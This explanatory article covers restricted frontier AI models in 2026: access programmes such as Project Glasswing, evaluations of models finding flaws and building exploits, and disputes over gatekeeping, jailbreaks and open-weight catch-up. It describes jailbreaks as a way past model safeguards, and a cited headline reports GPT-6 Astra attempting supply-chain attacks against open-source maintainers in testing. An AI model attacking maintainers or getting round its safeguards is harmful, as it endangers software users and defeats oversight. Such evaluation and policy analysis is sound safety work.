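# Restricted frontier AI models: the disputes over gatekeeping, jailbreaks and transparency

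## What is a restricted frontier model, and how did the practice begin?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A restricted model is one that its developer offers only to selected users, or to the public with some of its abilities blocked. The practice of restricting frontier models began in April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to release it to the general public. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations, mainly to look for security flaws in important software. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released their proprietary frontier models. By November, OpenAI and Google were also reserving versions of their strongest models for approved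 customers, and the US government had intervened twice to limit who could use a new model.

Anthropic's reason was computer security. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that someone can abuse. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack. Anyone who knew about the flaw could crash a machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The maintainers have since fixed it, but an attacker with the same model could have found it too and would have had no reason to report it. Skills like this are dual use, meaning useful to attackers and defenders alike. The same problem arises in biology. Anthropic tested a later Mythos model on one step in designing the viruses that carry gene therapies, and warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous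 virus.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Developers limit who gets access, watch for patterns of misuse and train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block any they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unblock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. How much safeguards and jailbreaks matter depends on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a user could already do with other tools. If a search engine would give the same answer, the uplift is close to zero.

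AI developers were withholding language models well before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with paragraphs of fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations cheaply. It first published a version less than a tenth of the size, without the training data or training code, and then released larger versions in steps over the next nine months. Some researchers accused the company of courting publicity. In August two graduates of Brown University trained and published a model of about the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the fear was a false alarm, or that withholding the model was a precaution with little downside that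 happened not to be needed. The GPT-2 case differs from that of Mythos in 2026 because OpenAI was deciding whether to release an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run, so that the developer can no longer withdraw it or filter its use. Mythos runs on servers under contract, so Anthropic can admit customers one at a time, keep records of what they do and cut them off. This allows arrangements between publishing a model and withholding it.

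### Three forms of restriction

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounted that news of the model got out early, when a draft blog post leaked from a misconfigured publishing system. On 7 April Anthropic officially announced the model along with Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in critical software before attackers have a comparable model. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners could use the model on their own code and on open-source code,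 and could stage mock attacks on their own systems.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to the security initiatives Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixed flaws it could disclose.

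On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of these partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic said it was not opening the model to everyone because a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

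One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is available to the public and has classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still in place.

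In the launch post Anthropic called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release", which is hard to reconcile with what it had written seven days before. This may be partly because the work was already well advanced. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the month before launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also remarked on how quickly the company had moved from a model that only a handful of organisations could use to a public version, in less than three months. Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement, and its current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

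OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved customers, a restriction the company had not chosen. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked it to begin with a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The administration lifted the limits after 12 days, once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, had examined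 the model, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July.

### The programmes at OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic could use Mythos, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which people who verify their identity get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. Individuals do this with a photo of a government-issued identity document (Willison, 2026). A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

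OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a user who asks for a working exploit for a publicly known vulnerability. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers ways to detect the flaw. The same model under Trusted Access writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but will not help to run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered from 7 May to defenders of critical infrastructure, also builds the tool for the live target and tries it out on the test server. Both a company checking its own defences and an attacker may need all of this help.

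OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than the public GPT-5.5, so vetted customers got fewer refusals, but it did not intend the model to be much more capable. That changed in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI says outperforms its general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI now runs this access through a programme with two levels, called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and Daybreak Red covers simulated attacks. Only selected Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber at first, with the rest of the Red level to follow within weeks.

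Google adopted the practice later. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) presented the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners access to Google's security tools. A month later, Google offered its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a select group of defenders in the programme before anyone else, and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Developers, businesses and consumers were to get the model after them (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

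### From April to December 2026

By October, access was no longer by invitation only. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic invited security teams to apply for one of three tiers of access and moved existing Glasswing members into one of them. Glasswing had by then helped to uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) conceded that this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In June it had already identified checking, reporting and patching vulnerabilities as the bottleneck.

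| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| 14 April | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders | OpenAI |
| 7 May | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners | Anthropic |
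| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies | Axios |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | Anthropic |
| 8 July | News that the administration has lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 | Axios |
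| 2 September | Google presents the Fairwind Program | Flynn |
| By 1 October | Google offers Gemini 4 Argon to selected defenders | Kovacs |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access to security teams | Anthropic |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers | Shao |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a version that the public cannot use. Anthropic's is Mythos 5.2, for which security teams and life scientists can apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's is GPT-6 Cyber, and Google's is Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is also restricted, though anyone can buy it. In most applications it sends flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5,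 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Restrictions have also spread below the top of the range. Anthropic's other public models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, block most cybersecurity work unless the user belongs to a vetted team.

### The three objections

On the day of the Mythos announcement, the independent software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. But he expected the caution to be warranted in this case, and he accepted the wait as a reasonable trade-off for giving trusted teams a head start. Critics since then have been less willing to accept it and have raised three objections.

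The gatekeeping objection is that a few companies, and lately a government, decide which organisations may protect themselves with the best tools. It is strongest against partners-only release, where everyone not on the list has to wait. The jailbreak objection is that people can get past the filters on a public version. It matters most for models like Fable 5, where only the filters keep ordinary customers from the abilities Anthropic reserves for its partners. The transparency objection, which applies to every form of restriction, is that developers publish too little for anyone else to judge how dangerous the models are or how well the safeguards work.

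A restriction is justified only if the danger is real, the barrier holds and outsiders can check both. If developers have exaggerated the danger, they are shutting out legitimate users for no benefit, even if the filter works well. If the danger is real but the filter leaks, determined attackers get the model's abilities while law-abiding defenders outside the programmes do not. If outsiders cannot check, the public has to trust the companies that sell the models. Answering one objection can also make another worse. A stricter filter stops more jailbreaks but turns away more honest users, and publishing details of unpatched flaws would help prove the danger but would also let attackers exploit those flaws.

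## Are the capabilities dangerous and scarce enough to justify holding a model back?

Keeping a model from the public protects people only if the model would give attackers real help that they cannot get elsewhere. That protection ends once attackers can download a comparable model or buy access to one whose filters they can bypass. The case for a restriction therefore depends on how many months rivals take to catch up and how much defenders fix in that time.

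When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it presented two skills together, finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. An exploit turns a flaw into a working attack, such as an input that lets an outsider run commands on someone else's machine. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can often manage with only the first, because a programmer can fix a flaw without knowing how to attack it. The evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws.

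### Finding flaws

Within two days of the announcement, AISLE, a Prague company that uses AI to find and repair vulnerabilities, disputed that this work needed a restricted model. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, extracted the code containing each of two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models. Each model got a single request and no tools.

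All eight models spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The 17-year-old flaw let a stranger on the network take complete control of an affected machine, but it is a simple mistake in which a program copies more data into a space than it can hold. The smallest of the eight models used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of the price of Mythos Preview.

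The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder. To find it, a model has to work out that when a counter passes its maximum and wraps around, two comparisons that should exclude each other can both be true. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and it proposed nearly the same fix that OpenBSD's maintainers had made. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recovered part of the chain. The other six failed, including Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but described the OpenBSD code as robust.

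Fort concluded that no model is best at security work in general. He also gave more than 25 models a short program that looks unsafe but is not. Several small open models correctly classified it as safe, while most of the expensive ones wrongly flagged it. But he first ran this test in May 2025, and the Claude models on sale in April 2026 passed it.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, which Fort had not done, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this test with seven models, running six of them three times and the other once. Every model had found the flaw in the original code on every run. On the repaired code, 13 of the 19 runs reported a flaw that was no longer there, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right each time. The usual mistake was to argue that a certain length could be negative, although the program stores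 it as a type that cannot hold negative values.

This greatly weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, because a model that flags almost all code will flag flawed code too. The problem grows with the size of the program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a vulnerability, and a model catches all ten but also flags 5% of the sound ones. About 500 of its 510 reports would be wrong. The small models would presumably do better on ordinary functions, because the repaired FreeBSD function differs from the flawed one by a single check and is therefore a harder case than most sound code. But they would have to do much better before a maintainer could use their results unfiltered.

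Isolating the code also removed what many security researchers consider the hard part, knowing where to look. Some of Fort's prompts contained hints too, such as advice to consider wraparound. Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper limit on how well the models would do if they searched a whole codebase without help. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), a test by the code-scanning software company Semgrep, three flagship models and two open-source ones all missed both flaws unless the testers gave them extremely revealing hints.

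Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* came to the opposite conclusion. Vidoc used two generally available models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a program that splits files into chunks and has the model inspect each one. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in three runs out of three, and Opus 4.6 did the same with the OpenBSD flaw, according to a summary, *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*. The difference in procedure probably explains much of the disagreement. Vidoc's program made the model read every part of a file closely, which automated roughly what Fort did by hand. But Vidoc, like Fort, was looking for flaws that Anthropic had already described, and Semgrep's *Mythos* argues that rediscovering a known flaw means little unless the testers also report how many false alarms came with it.

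Fort replied that isolating the right code is the job of the system around the model, and that Anthropic uses such a system too. Anthropic's researchers rank a project's files by how promising they look, run many copies of Mythos Preview on different files and filter the results. In June he added evidence from AISLE's own product. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counted three FreeBSD vulnerabilities publicly credited to each company, and said AISLE had found its three after the maintainers repaired the ones Anthropic showcased. In the April release of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web, AISLE received credit for five vulnerabilities and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

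Public credits are a rough measure because they depend on how long each team searched. Fort concedes that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of OpenSSL it examined or what it has yet to disclose. AISLE also has a product to sell. Still, the maintainers of these projects confirmed the flaws, so a small company using widely available models can evidently find serious vulnerabilities in some of the most closely inspected software. This is good evidence that defenders with enough expertise don't need Mythos, but weaker evidence about attackers, because AISLE had spent about a year building and running its system. A model that can do the same work with a simpler system would most help people who could not have built one like AISLE's.

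Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review includes a count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Partners gave similar accounts. The security firm Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, though the model had found no new classes of flaw.

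The spike does not show how much of this needed Mythos. Anthropic's credits paid for extensive searching, and OpenAI was funding similar work. If companies had spent as much searching with older models, they might have found many of the same flaws. A fair comparison would give Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same unfamiliar code. But the best models already scored close to the maximum on all the public tests Epoch AI found for detecting vulnerabilities in source code.

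Mythos Preview's clearest disappointment was its scan of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The scan listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. According to Fort, the curl team accepted one, of low severity, rejected three as false and classed the last as an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, called the hype "primarily marketing" and saw no sign that the model found flaws at a more advanced level than earlier tools had. Epoch AI took this to mean that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. That may be too generous, since Fort also reported twelve further vulnerabilities that curl's maintainers had confirmed since the scan. If those flaws were there in the spring, the scan missed them. But this was one scan of one program that people and machines had already searched many times, so it is weak evidence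 about how the model would perform on the less carefully written software that most organisations run.

### Building exploits

The advantage is much larger in turning flaws into attacks. Anthropic had its earlier model Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to build exploits for flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, and it succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more cases. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws.

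This is Anthropic's own test, but results on independent benchmarks are consistent with it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them, most of which test the ability to build exploits, into a single index and fitted a trend line to the scores of the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). At the previous pace of improvement, a model this strong would have arrived around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on general sale that spring, was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

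Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview and that its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI traced the similar scores to two causes. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the partners received a much stronger one. Several of the benchmarks were also so easy for both models that they could no longer show a difference. Newer tests, such as ExploitBench, could. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards full control. The wide intervals leave the exact size of Mythos Preview's lead uncertain, but Epoch AI had no doubt that it was ahead.

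Fort did not dispute this either. When he told his small models which defences FreeBSD lacked and asked how they would exploit the flaw, they described suitable methods. The real attack was too large for the space the flaw opened up, so Mythos Preview had split it over 15 separate requests. None of the small models thought of that, though several suggested other solutions, which Fort did not test. He placed the likely limit of their abilities between reasoning about an attack and inventing a way to carry it out, and he claims parity with Mythos only for finding flaws.

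Skill with exploits also makes a model better at finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI suspects that this is where Mythos Preview helped defenders most. The model's reports contained fewer false positives and ranked flaws better by severity, so people spent less time checking them. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, praised the model for this. Curl's maintainers also remarked on how few false positives there were, though in their case the number was low but the proportion was not.

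### Attacking a whole network

An exploit is one step in an attack. The attacker also has to find a target, get past its other defences and take something of value. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model starts with a foothold inside. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April, describes a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

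A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed the company network in six of ten attempts and, in three of ten, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten.

AISI's test networks had vulnerabilities built into them, no staff watching for intruders and few of the defensive tools that real companies install, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once given access, but that it was not yet known whether it would succeed against good defences. The scores may understate the danger in one respect, because the models were still making progress when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and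 an attacker with more money could have let them continue.

Since then AISI has built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model that summer, never did. AISI's concern in April that its targets were too poorly defended to prove much therefore applies much less to the best models of late 2026 than it did to Mythos Preview.

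### How long the lead lasts

Scarcity depends most on open-weight models, which their developers cannot restrict after release. AISI measures how far these trail closed models by finding the closed model that scored about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. It regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

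The estimate comes mainly from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the simulated company network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many of them and few networks. A model that stalls halfway through a network may also have lost track of its plan rather than lacked hacking skill. A full attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model.

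CAISI, the US testing body that examined GPT-5.6 before its wider release, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills equal to those of Opus 4.6. Two companies that tested GLM-5.2 on investigating incidents and finding flaws found it equal to the leading American models on sale, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). It makes sense that the gap was smallest on these tasks, because older and smaller models had already done well at finding flaws.

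AISI pointed out that none of this showed how long open-weight developers would take to match the jump Mythos Preview had made in April. The next test was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached full control on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, where the strongest models averaged 20. On the company network, it averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models, but it completed the whole network in one of ten attempts. In April only Mythos Preview had ever done so, and by July four closed models on public sale had done it as well.

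In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of crashing programs through known flaws, just above Mythos 5 at 83.8%. That result is weak evidence of how the two models compare, since Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially unable to distinguish top models anymore. GLM-5.3 was well behind on ExploitBench.

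Researchers at Anthropic nevertheless treated GLM-5.3 as the end of the head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that open models with Mythos-like abilities "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to call GLM-5.3 dangerous, but the statement also weakens Anthropic's own case for keeping Mythos Preview restricted. On Epoch AI's index, however, GLM-5.3 only matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counting back from August gives January or February, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview.

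Moonshot AI released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security than the one from April. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the protections included real-time antivirus software and up-to-date machines, and Kimi K3.1 Pro got round them in some runs. The weights came out about five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after Mythos Preview. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

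Closed rivals caught up faster. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September, got a perfect score on ExploitBench and was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest level of concern. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the model succeeded about twice as often as Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks.

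| Model | When and how the public got it | Test | Result | Mythos result on the same test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April, with safeguards | Company network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (Preview, newer version) | *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack* |
| Kimi K3 | July, open weights | Company network | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 (Preview, newer version) | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August, open weights | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | eWeek |
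| GPT-6 Astra | September, with safeguards | CyScenarioBench | 59% | 29.2% (Preview), 36.7% (Mythos 5) | Irregular; Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November, open weights | One of AISI's new networks | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 (Mythos 5) | AIAIAI.FYI |

When the lead ended depends on which of these models attackers could use. The testers ran the American closed models with their safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers do not have. If the safeguards on public models hold, the restriction on Mythos Preview kept its abilities from most attackers until an open-weight model caught up five to seven months later, depending on whether GLM-5.3 counts. If attackers can get past the safeguards, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was small from the start for attacks on networks, larger for building exploits, and gone by September.

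### What defenders gained from the time

Even a short head start for defenders can do lasting good, because a flaw that a maintainer repairs in June is no use to an attacker who gets a strong model in November. Fasano and colleagues make this argument for Glasswing, whose partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in its first phase.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the stakes were so high. In early autumn he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an existing problem speeding up. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. That was before Black October, the name security specialists gave to a rush of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, and before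 a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

Lambert's argument has a weakness even without the events of October. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent almost five months finding and fixing flaws with stronger models than attackers had. A quiet September could mean either that the danger was never great or that this head start worked. October's turmoil is just as hard to interpret, because many of the people finding flaws in the wave of disclosures are defenders. Lambert is right, though, that a working exploit is still several steps from serious harm and that April's predictions of chaos have not come true so far.

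A head start helps only as far as maintainers use it to repair the flaws that models find, and Glasswing fell behind on repairs, as Anthropic conceded. Attackers can now use a model as strong as Mythos 5 to look for every flaw that was still open when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared. The backlog also weakens the claim that Anthropic should have given everyone access at once, because more people searching would have added reports to a queue that maintainers could not clear. Wider access would have helped more if it had gone to people writing repairs.

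Fixing software flaws can help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix before their users receive it, and attackers can work out the flaw by reading the fix. This used to take rare skill. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 try to build attacks on Firefox from fixes, using only what was public when each version came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user who merely opened the attacker's web page would have given away files from their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 in experiments and preparation. The fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired after the researchers reported it.

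The same approach failed against Chrome at a similar total cost, so the danger varies between products. But the Firefox result affects how much a head start helps defenders. A programme that finds thousands of flaws also leads to thousands of published fixes. Once attackers have a capable open-weight model, they can use each fix to find a flaw that remains on every machine that has not updated. Ament and colleagues recommend that projects keep fixes private until they can ship them and release updates faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but that may still be too slow against an attack that takes less than two days to build.

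By December 2026, withholding a model at the level of Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 gives defenders little extra time, because anyone can download a comparable one. The case for withholding newer models is stronger. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every run it finished. If open-weight developers stay four to seven months behind, one of them will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

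## Who gets access from the developer, and who is left out?

A developer that holds a model back also chooses which defenders may use it. Anthropic first gave about 50 organisations, most of them large and American, access to Mythos Preview. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay from April 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie objected that a private company was deciding on its own which critical infrastructure to defend first. They argued that Anthropic will miss things because its staff, money and expertise are limited, and that if it misses something in the software of a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision will be harmed.

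Schneier and Lie argue for wider access partly on technical grounds. Language models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects and the big browsers. Software for industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks is much rarer in that data, so a model working alone is more likely to overlook its flaws. An attacker who knows one of these systems well could supply the missing knowledge and leave the rest to the model. Defenders also need both the model and this knowledge, but many of the people who have the knowledge work outside the 50 organisations with access. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted Anthropic to admit academics and specialists in these fields, though not necessarily the general public.

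Schneier and Lie offered no measurements of how Mythos Preview performs on unusual software, and later evidence is mixed. In AISI's tests, the model sometimes took over a simulated industrial control system without a specialist's help. Attackers may therefore need less expertise than Schneier and Lie assumed, which makes it more worrying to leave such systems undefended. But one reader of Schneier's blog asked whether anyone needs Mythos to find flaws in industrial and medical software, since it is usually so insecure. If that reader is right, weaker models on public sale could already find many of these flaws, much as AISLE's small models spotted the simple mistake in FreeBSD.

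### Why keep the list short?

Every organisation with access is another place where someone could steal or misuse an account. Another reader complained that Schneier and Lie had ignored this, and asked how much worse it would get once professors shared the model with their graduate students. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance per month of having an account stolen or misused, independently of the others. The chance of this happening to at least one organisation in a month is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200, and over 99% with 5,000.

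These figures are only an illustration, and a stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights because Anthropic can close the account. But two weeks after the launch, FStech's *European banks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos ‘soon’* cited a Bloomberg report that cast doubt on how secure even the small rollout was. Some of the people waiting for access also supported the limits. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get the model but he thought it right to limit access for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

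Giving the largest software makers access first also protects many people who never use the model. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital and regional bank that installs the update benefits. Schneier and Lie accept this and call it sensible to let these companies patch first. Their disagreement with Anthropic is limited to software that no big vendor maintains, how soon other defenders should get access, and whether Anthropic should be the one to decide.

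### The June expansion

Anthropic partly answered the objection in June, when it extended Glasswing to industries that the first group had barely covered, including utilities, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners were companies or non-profits whose code a large number of other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, but Anthropic did not specify these requirements in its announcement.

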